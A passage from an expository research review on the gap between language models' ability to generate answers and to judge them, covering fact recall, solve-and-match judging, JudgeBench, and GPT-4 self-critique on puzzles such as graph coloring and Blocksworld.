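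A model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, so Song and colleagues' starting assumption, that recall depends only on whether a model has learned the fact, is too simple. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it when given the passage that leads up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

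Part of the problem was the direction of the question. A model that has read that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club may be able to say where Oasis first played, but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Reading a fact in one direction therefore seems to be enough for a model to recognize it in both, but not always to recall it in both.

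The two studies of commercial models report different effects of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models trained to reason could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning left recall unchanged and made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none, while Davidson and colleagues compared medium effort with low, so the results may differ because a little reasoning brings most of the benefit. Reasoning may also help more with facts that a model can reach through related ones, such as a band's early shows, than with facts like the closing value of an index on a particular day.

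### From facts to other tasks

The invented facts are the best evidence that exposure has an effect of its own. As training went on, the gap opened, usually closed, and opened again, even though the formal check for each fact stayed the same. How much work the check takes therefore cannot explain these changes. By contrast, the low verifier gain on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU fits either explanation.

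Davidson and colleagues do not extend their findings to every task. They separate three kinds of generation–verification gap:

- A *factual* gap is the difference between recognizing and recalling. Researchers can score it objectively and trace it to particular training sentences.
- A *computational* gap arises where finding a solution takes more work than checking one, as in Sudoku. Scoring is again objective, but the skill seems to draw on a large and scattered set of training examples.
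- An *aesthetic* gap is the ability to recognize good writing or art without being able to produce it. There is no objective score, and the relevant training text is probably more scattered still.

This division is useful for classifying tasks, but it does not show how a model handles them. Kambhampati's argument implies that models may treat a computational task much as they treat a factual one, by matching it to something familiar. Song and colleagues' suggestion about Sudoku also supports this possibility.

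If training exposure determines how well models judge, they should judge best on tasks where people often check answers in writing. Websites are full of corrected homework and explanations of why a program fails, but few people write out how they checked a Sudoku grid or a block-stacking plan. Models should therefore judge school mathematics and everyday code better than puzzles and plans, even when the puzzles are formally easier to check. They should get worse at judging a familiar task when it is put in unfamiliar words, and better after training on worked examples of checking. The gap between judging and generating facts should be widest for facts that are neither famous nor obscure.

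This view would be doubtful if models could check a newly invented puzzle as well as a familiar one of the same computational complexity. It would also be doubtful if models remained poor at one kind of check after extensive training on it, but did well on checks of lower computational complexity after the same amount of training.

Such tests are hard to run on existing tasks because developers rarely disclose their training data, so anyone can attribute a success to similar training examples and a failure to their absence. The work a check takes and the model's exposure to it may also be correlated, since people probably write out easy checks more often than laborious ones. Researchers would have to invent the tasks, as Davidson and colleagues invented their facts, and then vary the work each check takes and the number of training examples separately.

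## The view that judging takes the ability to solve

According to the third account, language models judge an answer much as a teacher without an answer key often does, by solving the problem and comparing results. On this view, they judge well only when they can solve the problem themselves. Having a short formal check available makes little difference, because the model solves the problem instead of carrying out the check.

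### Solving first, then comparing

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call this strategy "solve-and-match". Some algebra shows how well it would work. Suppose each question has one correct answer. Let s be the chance that the judge's own answer is right. Let c be the chance that, when the judge's answer is wrong, it is the same wrong answer as the submitted one. The judge then accepts a correct submission with probability s and a wrong one with probability (1 − s)c, so:

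balanced accuracy = [s + 1 − (1 − s)c] / 2

In open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers rarely match by chance, so c is near zero. A judge that solves 60% of the problems has a balanced accuracy of 80%, and nearly all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. If many models make the same mistake on a problem, c is higher, and the judge accepts errors it would have made itself.

When a question has only a few options, the strategy can do worse than tossing a coin. With three options, a judge that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues found that some judges scored below 50% on hard questions about reasoning in ordinary language, some of which had three options, and they explain the low scores this way.

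The formula implies that balanced accuracy can equal s when c is 1 but never falls below it, whereas supporters of this account often add that judging seldom exceeds solving. A model that judges less accurately than it solves is therefore failing to use an ability it has.

### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept those it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer: 154 on academic knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Judges saw each pair twice, once in each order, and got no credit if their two choices conflicted.

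Tan and colleagues also had four of the judges solve the questions themselves. These are the percentages each model got right:

| Model | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Programming: solving | Programming: judging | All: solving | All: judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 75 | 74 | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 | 66 | 88 | 64 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63 | 70 | 67 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
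| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38 | 64 | 64 | 26 | 40 | 47 |

The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and they rank the four models in the same order. The scores are close partly by coincidence, because opposite differences cancel in the average. All four models judged mathematics better than they solved it, but judged programs worse than they wrote them. One possible reason is that a judge can easily compare its own final number with the submitted one, whereas two correct programs may look completely different. There were only 42 programming pairs, so each is worth 2.4 points, but the deficits of 14 to 38 points are too large and consistent to be noise.

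The prompt's instruction for judges to write their own answer before looking at the pair also made the result more likely. When GPT-4o named the better answer without explanation, its overall score fell from 57% to 51% and its mathematics score from 75% to 66%. Solving first may explain the higher scores under the longer prompt, but that prompt also included an instruction to analyze both answers.

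These totals don't show whether a model judged correctly on the same questions that it solved. Zhou and colleagues report that *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question itself. This would also explain why answer keys helped even a very small judge so much in the grading experiment by Chandak and colleagues, since a judge with a key no longer has to solve the question.

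### Fifteen models as solvers and judges

Zhou and colleagues studied the relation in much more detail. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both generator and judge. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models. Each judge then read eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

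Judges accepted more of the correct answers when the problems were easier, as solve-and-match predicts. One of the hardest problems shows why. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a color, and returning either of those two makes the bags match. The answer is 2/6, or one-third, which a small Qwen model found. GPT-4o, as judge, insisted that only the ball Alice had moved would do, calculated one-fifth, and rejected the correct answer. (Even on its own mistaken premise, the chance would have been one-sixth.)

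The share of wrong answers that judges rejected showed no consistent trend with difficulty. Solve-and-match can account for this too, since a judge with a wrong answer of its own will still correctly reject most other wrong answers because they differ from its own. However, two models that reasoned at length before judging rejected a larger share of wrong answers on easier problems.

Averaged over all problems, a judge's balanced accuracy rose roughly in line with its own success at solving. The relation changed shape when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty:

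- On medium problems, which the 15 models solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, judging rose with solving in nearly a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard ones, solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, judging in mathematics levelled off at about 65% once a judge could solve 10% to 20% of them. In the other two domains it hardly rose at all.
- On easy ones, solved in 80% to 90% of attempts, judging rose steadily until a judge could solve about 90%. Beyond that point, small differences in solving went with large differences in judging.

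The plateau on hard mathematics is a problem for the simple version of this account. Under the formula, with c near zero, balanced accuracy should keep rising, from 60% for a judge that solves a fifth of the problems to 75% for one that solves half. The correlation on medium problems also does not show that models judge well because they can solve, since larger and better-trained models tend to be better at both.

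Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole tasks. Having another model judge the answers tended to help more on tasks that models solved more often, but this was not necessarily true of self-verification.

### Visible and hidden errors

How well a judge detects mistakes also depends on which model made them. Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems that all of them sometimes got wrong, so that the stronger generators' mistakes would not simply come from harder problems. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Some of this drop may be because the two Qwen models are similar, since judges tend to accept solutions that resemble their own. But nearly all the judges were worse at detecting errors by stronger generators.

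Another of their examples shows how a contradiction in a wrong answer can help a judge catch it. Two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Of the 36 combinations, 25 consist of two odd primes and one consists of two 2s, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly observed that a 2 and an odd prime make an odd sum, but then counted those combinations as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out 13/18. GPT-4o overlooked the two 2s, stating that both primes must be odd, but reasoned consistently from there, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted its wrong answer.

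The same judge had solved this problem when reading Llama's answer. It evidently did not solve it again when reading GPT-4o's, or it would have found the mismatch. Judges therefore sometimes follow the submitted argument and look for an error in it, rather than solving the problem themselves and comparing answers.

How visible errors are therefore depends on the task and its usual wrong answers, and is separate from how hard the task is to solve. An error is visible if the answer contradicts itself or the question, like the invented two-dollar bonus in the babysitting problem. It is hidden if the answer is consistent and a judge would have to do independent work to find what is missing. Written working tends to make errors more visible than a bare name or number does, but a capable writer can also use it to defend a wrong answer coherently.

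On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o as the judge cut the lead of Gemma-2 27B over Gemma-2 9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch. When the answers came from strong generators, filtering with GPT-4o helped little more than filtering with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A judge that only compares final answers should miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with solutions to mathematics problems. They kept the correct final answer but removed a step, shuffled the steps, substituted a circular argument, or deleted a necessary fact from the question. Nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, graded the results.

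All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was right, o1 marked down 25% of solutions, GPT-5 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of them, 83%. A group of 195 people solved 81% of easier problems and marked down 75% of the flawed solutions. The models' written reasoning (or a summary of it) often showed them working out the answer, finding that it matched, and then overlooking or excusing the flaw.

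Sun and colleagues tested four open models. They took flawed solutions that each model had approved and added one to the final answer. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts, although the steps were unchanged. The final answer clearly influences how a model judges the steps. The experiment is less conclusive about whether models judge by re-solving the problem, because the altered answer may contradict the line before it, and a judge could notice that without solving anything.

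Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The "circular" solution uses invented principles to justify the answer of 20 trucks, but it also includes a check that 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which is defensible because the check is sound. People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step. A judge that only has to filter final answers makes no mistake by accepting these solutions. The failures matter more when the task is to produce sound reasoning, as in a proof.

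### When judging falls below solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) makes a stronger claim: models are often less accurate at judging answers than at solving the same tasks. It reports this for several model families, on multiple-choice questions, program writing and problems with many steps, along with three findings about the judges:

- They are more reliable at accepting correct answers than at rejecting wrong ones.
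- They miss small, local errors in answers that are nearly correct.
- They become more accurate when the prompt lists explicit criteria, known as a rubric.

This counts against solve-and-match, though people could easily take it as the strongest support for the solving account. A judge that solved each problem and compared answers would do at least as well at balanced judging as at solving. In open-ended tasks, it would typically err by rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. A bias toward acceptance suggests instead that the judge follows the submitted reasoning and finds it plausible.

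A rubric may help because, like an answer key, it supplies some of what the judge would otherwise have to work out. But the judge still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that researchers have done little to test how reliably models do this, and that the long, complex outputs of AI agents make it harder.

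The idea that models can produce what they cannot judge goes back at least to *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten, at least one model wrote better answers than people but was worse at picking the correct answer from a list. Hidden errors again made a large difference. GPT-4 always chose the correct summary of a news article when the alternatives were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases.

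The paradox is that a person who wrote as well as GPT-4 would be expected to judge better than GPT-4 did. This does not imply that GPT-4 judged worse than it wrote. West and colleagues also found that success at generating and success at choosing were less correlated across tasks in GPT-4 than in people, whereas one would expect the opposite if models judged by solving.

### Learning to judge without learning to solve

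The invented facts in the previous section are an exception to this view, because models could recognize answers they could not recall. Davidson and colleagues also cite evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it.

Trained judges are also exceptions. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers, usually on examples of better and worse ones. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct answer in 62% of pairs, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B did so in 41%. This comparison favors the reward model, which gives each answer a single score, so its choice cannot change with the order of the answers. Still, 62% is well above the 50% it would get by guessing, and higher than GPT-4o's 57%.

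Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that learning to judge need not involve learning to generate. They considered a judge that scores an answer by how much training has raised the probability of the model writing it:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive constant. Suppose the judge must score every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one. Training can achieve this by multiplying the probability of each correct answer by e^(δ/β), leaving those of wrong answers unchanged, and then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one. Rescaling lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the difference of δ remains. The total probability of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If e^(δ/β) is ten, a model that used to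 find a correct answer once in a million attempts now finds one about once in 100,000, even though it judges perfectly.

The theorem shows that such a judge can exist, but not that training will produce one. So Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. These cycles are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. The model learned to score correct cycles above incorrect ones in 99.3% of new test pairs, but it did not generate any correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

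This refutes the claim that a model must be able to solve a task to judge it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary judges, which receive an instruction but no training on the task. Ranking a correct cycle above an incorrect one is also easier than deciding whether a single cycle is correct.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, tested a setup closer to ordinary use. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, examined one solution for each distinct answer and could choose one. In one version, it had to quote the facts that each solution relied on and check whether they supported the method. Compared with taking the most common answer, this version raised accuracy by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on a set of competition problems and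 3.5 on a harder exam. When the larger model could reason freely, the gains were 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points.

When the small models checked their own answers by the first method, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. On GSM8K, the large checker was 47.5 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, but the small models were only 1.6 times as likely. The ratio would have to exceed about 32 to justify overruling three matching answers in favor of a single different one. In one case, a small model quoted the rule that a girl earns four dollars for each lawn-mowing "after the first 4 times", then approved a calculation that counted every mowing, repeating the misreading it had made when solving the problem.

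Agrawal and colleagues say their method works without re-solving, meaning that it does not ask the small models for further answers. The large checker could still have solved the problems as it reasoned. Half of the problems were rewritten versions, which the researchers kept only if this checker solved them. They did not measure how many of the original problems it could solve. The results are therefore as consistent with the view that judging takes the ability to solve as they are with the opposing view.

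### Separating solving from exposure

If judging depends on solving, models should fail to check Sudoku grids and block-stacking plans they could not have produced, even when the check is short. They should judge school mathematics well. Being able to write a program or a summary should help them less in judging one, because many different versions are acceptable and comparing one with the model's own version is of little use.

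The exposure account makes several of the same predictions. A model trained on a lot of worked mathematics will probably be good at solving problems, and its training data will also include many examples of people checking solutions. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to change one ability without changing the other.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models either to generate solutions or to check their own. Training on checking made them much better judges, including of other models' solutions. Training on generation improved judging only marginally and sometimes made it worse. If judging depended mainly on the ability to solve, training on generation should have helped much more. The two abilities are not fully separate, though, because training on checking also made the models better at solving.

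Another test keeps the problem easy but makes the solution look unfamiliar. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, gave open models step-by-step solutions to linear equations to judge. Models that judged standard solutions accurately often failed when the steps were valid but unusual, and without further training they wrongly rejected 75.6% to 85.3% of such solutions. Familiarity with the usual layout explains these errors better than solve-and-match, which cannot easily account for them because the answers were correct and linear equations are simple to solve.

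A more direct test would be to have a model solve a problem several times, then ask it to judge a wrong answer it often gave and a different wrong answer that is equally plausible and equally common in training text. If the model judges by solving the problem and comparing answers, it should accept its own usual mistake far more often than the other one, whereas if it relies on familiarity, it should accept both about equally often.

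## Puzzles and plans: does an easy formal check make judging easy?

The three accounts differ most on puzzles and plans. The cost account predicts that models judge solutions much better than they produce them, while the other two predict that models have trouble judging them. Stechly and colleagues tested this on GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, with four tasks.

### Four tasks and their checking programs

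In the Game of 24, the solver combines four given numbers, using each exactly once, to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. The checking program confirms that the expression uses the right numbers, then calculates its value.

In graph coloring, the solver gives each point of a graph a color so that no line joins two points of the same color. The prompt states how many colors are allowed, which is the smallest number that suffices. The core of the checking program is a single loop:

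```
for a, b in lines:
    if color[a] == color[b]:
        reject
```

One of the test graphs has 14 points, 17 lines and three colors. There are 3^14 ways to color it, or about 4.8 million, but the loop makes only 17 comparisons. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives a slightly longer routine that also counts the colors. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of points and lines.

In Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, a hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or lift it off one. The hand holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top. Suppose the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. A correct plan takes yellow off orange, puts it down, picks up orange and stacks it on red. Stechly and colleagues checked plans with VAL, an existing validator that applies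 the actions in order.

The fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the words. A plan might contain the action "succumb object a", which requires a condition called "pain". A program can treat both versions the same way because only the labels differ.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 write an answer, then judge it in a separate query and write a critique if it rejected the answer. The critique and all earlier attempts went into the prompt for the next try, for up to 15 rounds. They compared this with the same loop using a sound verifier, a program that accepts only correct answers. They also tried the sound verifier without feedback, asking GPT-4 the original question again each time. Each task had 100 problems.

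| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Sound verifier with feedback | Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts | Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36–38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 34–38% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60–87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 6–10% | 9% | 14% |

Self-critique raised accuracy on Blocksworld by 15 points but lowered it on the Game of 24, Mystery Blocksworld and graph coloring. Of those three falls, only the one on graph coloring is too large to be chance.

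A sound verifier helped on every task, mostly because it allowed more attempts. Fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback, and used fewer tokens because the prompt did not grow. Without a verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers left accuracy within two points of a single attempt. If GPT-4 had had a 16% chance of coloring any given graph correctly on each attempt, 15 attempts would have solved 93% of the graphs. They solved 40%, so on many graphs GPT-4 had almost no chance of producing a correct coloring, and even a perfect verifier could add little.

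Stechly and colleagues conclude that the detail of the feedback made very little difference. That is true of three tasks but not of Blocksworld, where accuracy was 60% when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error. Detail also helped in two later papers. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) trained models to reason explicitly about what each action requires and changes. For Llama-3, detailed feedback then beat a bare pass or fail by 5 points on Blocksworld and 15 on the disguised version. In *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026), feedback from a constraint solver helped every model tested, including GPT-5.5, more than feedback on validity alone.

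Even the sound verifier rejected some correct answers. In one logged exchange on 1, 1, 4 and 6, GPT-4 gave the correct expression (6 / (1 / 4)) × 1, but put a sentence of explanation in front of it. The program rejected the answer as malformed. GPT-4 then dropped the final 1, which made the expression wrong.

A poor judge alone doesn't explain the fall on graph coloring from 16% to 2%. If a judge rejected everything and gave no feedback, the system would end up submitting its fifteenth attempt, which should be right about as often as the first. GPT-4's later attempts must therefore have got worse, and misleading critiques are the likely reason. Late in one exchange, GPT-4 complained that points 3 and 9 had the same color and shared a line, though no line joined them. It then recolored point 9 in the next attempt, which removed a real clash with point 6 that the critique had not mentioned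 but created a new one with point 0.

### Counting the verdicts

To measure judging on its own, Stechly and colleagues built a pool of candidate answers. For graph coloring and the two planning tasks, they prepared five candidates for each of 100 problems: a correct answer, a random one, one of GPT-4's own, and two with deliberate faults. A faulty coloring had one wrong line or used too many colors. A faulty plan contained an impossible action or stopped short of the goal. For the Game of 24, they prepared four candidates for each of 1,000 puzzles: a correct expression, a random one, one with a wrong number, and one with a wrong operation. They also added 100 of GPT-4's own answers.

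The table below uses their error counts. The last two columns follow from the counts and the definition of verifier gain.

| Task | Correct answers in pool | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of rejecting everything | Verifier gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 1,029 of 4,100 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 87.0% | 74.9% | +46.7 points |
| Graph coloring | 118 of 500 | 6.5% | 95.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% | −6.9 points |
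| Blocksworld | 155 of 500 | 18.6% | 15.5% | 82.4% | 69.0% | +36.2 points |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 103 of 500 | 0.5% | 97.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | +39.4 points |

On graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Only 5 of the 30 colorings it accepted were correct, a smaller share than among all the colorings it judged. Its accuracy was 72.4%, lower than it would have scored by rejecting every coloring. The large gain on Mystery Blocksworld means little because GPT-4 accepted only five plans there, three of them correct.

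The Blocksworld accuracy in the table corrects the published figure. Both the 2024 preprint and Stechly and colleagues' 2025 ICLR version give it as 71.8%, or 359 of 500. But they also report 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections, a total of 88 errors, which leaves 412 correct verdicts, or 82.4%. The published count is 53 too low, and GPT-4 accepted exactly 53 of its own correct plans, so the count may have left those out. A breakdown by type of plan gives 49 false acceptances instead of 64, which would make the accuracy 85.4%. By any of these figures, GPT-4 was a useful but unreliable judge of Blocksworld plans.

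The pool also makes judging look more useful than it was in the self-critique loop. It includes 100 random plans, which GPT-4 would be unlikely to submit itself, and GPT-4 rejected them all. On a sample of 100 of its own plans, it accepted 53 of the 55 correct ones and 17 of the 45 wrong ones. Its verifier gain on that sample was 21 points, compared with 36 for the whole pool. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?*, an earlier study by Valmeekam and the same group, also found that false acceptances were the main problem in judging plans.

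GPT-4 often gave the right verdict on a plan for the wrong reason. It rejected 98 of the 100 plans that stopped short of the goal, but identified this fault in only 12 cases. It rejected 70 of the 100 plans with a deliberately impossible action, and correctly named both the action and the unmet condition in 8. It named both correctly in none of the 40 plans of its own that contained an impossible action. The improvement on Blocksworld therefore probably came from getting another attempt after a rejection, with little contribution from the content of the critiques.

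The Game of 24 gives the clearest support for the view that an easy formal check makes judging easy. GPT-4 solved only 5% of the puzzles it attempted, but accepted 79% of correct expressions and rejected 90% of wrong ones. The solving test used 100 puzzles from the harder end of a list, while the judging test used the whole list, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, a judge that relied on finding the answer itself could hardly have done this well. The result also fits the exposure account, since training text contains plenty of worked arithmetic.

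### Why correct colorings fail

Checking a graph coloring seems even easier than checking arithmetic, so the failure there is surprising. It happens partly because a coloring is correct only if *every* line joins two points of different colors, so a judge that checks each line in turn has many chances to reject a correct coloring by mistake.

Suppose the judge wrongly reports a clash on a good line with probability e, independently for each line. It accepts a correct coloring of a graph with m lines with probability

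(1 − e)^m.

A judge with a 5% false alarm rate per line accepts a correct coloring with 20 lines 36% of the time (0.95^20), and one with 40 lines 13% of the time. It therefore rejects most correct colorings of either size.

GPT-4 also made mistakes about lines that did not exist, typically by claiming that a line joined two points of the same color. It did this for 72 of the 100 colorings that Stechly and colleagues had prepared as correct. The checking program only compares points that a line joins, but a judge prone to this mistake can raise a false alarm on any pair of same-colored points. If 14 points have three colors in groups of five, five and four, there are 26 such pairs, and a judge with a 5% error rate on each would accept only 26% of correct colorings.

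False alarms do not explain everything, however. Suppose a wrong coloring has one real clash, which the judge overlooks with probability u. The judge accepts that coloring with probability u(1 − e)^(m−1), so it favors correct colorings over wrong ones by a factor of

(1 − e) / u,

which does not depend on the number of lines. If both error rates are 5%, the judge accepts 36% of correct colorings and 1.9% of wrong ones, a ratio of 19. Such a judge would be a very good filter, though a wasteful one. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colorings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its rare acceptances were no better than chance. It was not carrying out the check with occasional slips. For most of the colorings it accepted, it apparently did not carry out the check at all.

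The same lopsidedness appears in the Game of 24. When Stechly and colleagues changed one operation in a correct expression, GPT-4 calculated the new value correctly only 47.5% of the time but gave the right verdict 92.1% of the time. A miscalculated value is rarely 24, so arithmetic errors seldom make GPT-4 accept a wrong expression, but almost any error in evaluating a correct expression makes it reject that expression.

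Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before its verdict raised its judging accuracy on the Game of 24 to 98.8%. With this judge, the self-critique loop solved 32% of the puzzles, up from 3%, though the judge wrote 17 times as much text. On graph coloring, the false rejection rate fell from 96% to 60% and the verifier gain rose from −7 to +30 points, but the loop solved none of the 100 graphs. Using a judge with those error rates to filter fresh attempts should have solved more graphs than a single attempt, so either the judge did worse on GPT-4's own colorings or its critiques again made the later attempts worse.

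*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) found that later reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes invented lines as GPT-4 had. They did this while working on coloring problems, and so declared that a graph could not be colored when it could. The models were solving problems rather than judging solutions, but a judge has to read the same list of lines.

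### The same plans in other words

The two versions of Blocksworld come closest to a controlled comparison of the three accounts. The formal check is the same for each action in both versions, so the amount of computation it requires cannot explain why GPT-4 rejected a far larger share of correct plans in the disguised wording. It rejected 97.1% of them in that wording, and still rejected 72.8% when it reasoned before judging.

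Training exposure easily explains this, since training text contains many descriptions of people stacking and moving blocks and hardly any of succumbing objects. However, GPT-4 also solved far fewer problems when the wording changed. It solved 40% of the ordinary problems and accepted 85% of the correct plans for them, while the figures for the disguised problems were 4% and 3%. The disguised figures are almost what one would expect from a judge that solves the problem itself and compares plans. On the ordinary problems, though, such a judge would accept at most about 40% of correct plans, and fewer if it wrote a different correct plan of its own. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against the simple cost account and moderate evidence for exposure, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4 judged disguised plans badly because it could not make them. The disguise may also have made the rules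 themselves harder to follow, since the new words have misleading everyday meanings.

### Sudoku on a 4-by-4 grid

Song and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, mentioned above as a difficulty for both the cost and the exposure accounts, compared different models on the same type of puzzle. They used all 288 puzzles in a set of 4-by-4 grids, each with one solution. A full check takes 48 lookups, because each grid has four rows, four columns and four boxes, with four cells in each. The models reasoned before answering and before judging, and the judges had explicit guidelines for the check.

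| Qwen-2 model | Correct without filtering | Generation–verification gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Filtering almost tripled the accuracy of the largest model, to about 26%. If all the puzzles were equally hard, this would mean the model was about 3.6 times as likely to accept a correct grid as a wrong one. In the other model families that Song and colleagues tested, again only the largest models, such as Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, gained noticeably.

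A shortage of correct grids does not explain why the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. It answered each puzzle 128 times, so at 2.1% accuracy it produced an average of 2.7 correct grids per puzzle for a judge to find. Occasional slips by the judge do not explain it either. As with graph coloring, a judge that made the 48 lookups with a few mistakes would still have accepted correct grids more often than wrong ones.

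These results support a weaker version of the cost account. An easy check gives a model an advantage only if the model can carry it out, but the advantage may then be large. The 17-point gap on Sudoku is much bigger than any gain the same model got from judging its own answers on grade-school mathematics. This version also fits the results of Lu and colleagues, whose models gained a good deal from judging one another's Sudoku grids. There is some support for the solving account too, since the only Qwen-2 model that judged well was the one that solved the most puzzles. But that model still got more than nine in ten puzzles wrong, so its judging can't have depended mainly on finding the solution first.

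### Spelling out the check

If models fail because they do not carry out the check, telling them how to do it should help. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested this at Google DeepMind with models from October 2024. Their loop resembled the one for GPT-4, but in the prompt they gave the judge the puzzle's formal rules and told it, for each action in the plan, to look up the action's requirements, check that they are met, then apply the action and write down the resulting state.

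Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks on its first attempt. Self-critique raised this to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote of five verdicts. Replacing the model's own judgment with a sound verifier raised it to 91.5%. Self-critique also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. It did not help the much smaller Gemma 2 27B, which is consistent with the Sudoku results.

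Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the judge's prompt, using 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks:

| Instructions to the judge | First attempt | After ten rounds of critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of the puzzle and three steps for each action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Three steps for each action, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only to reason step by step about the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

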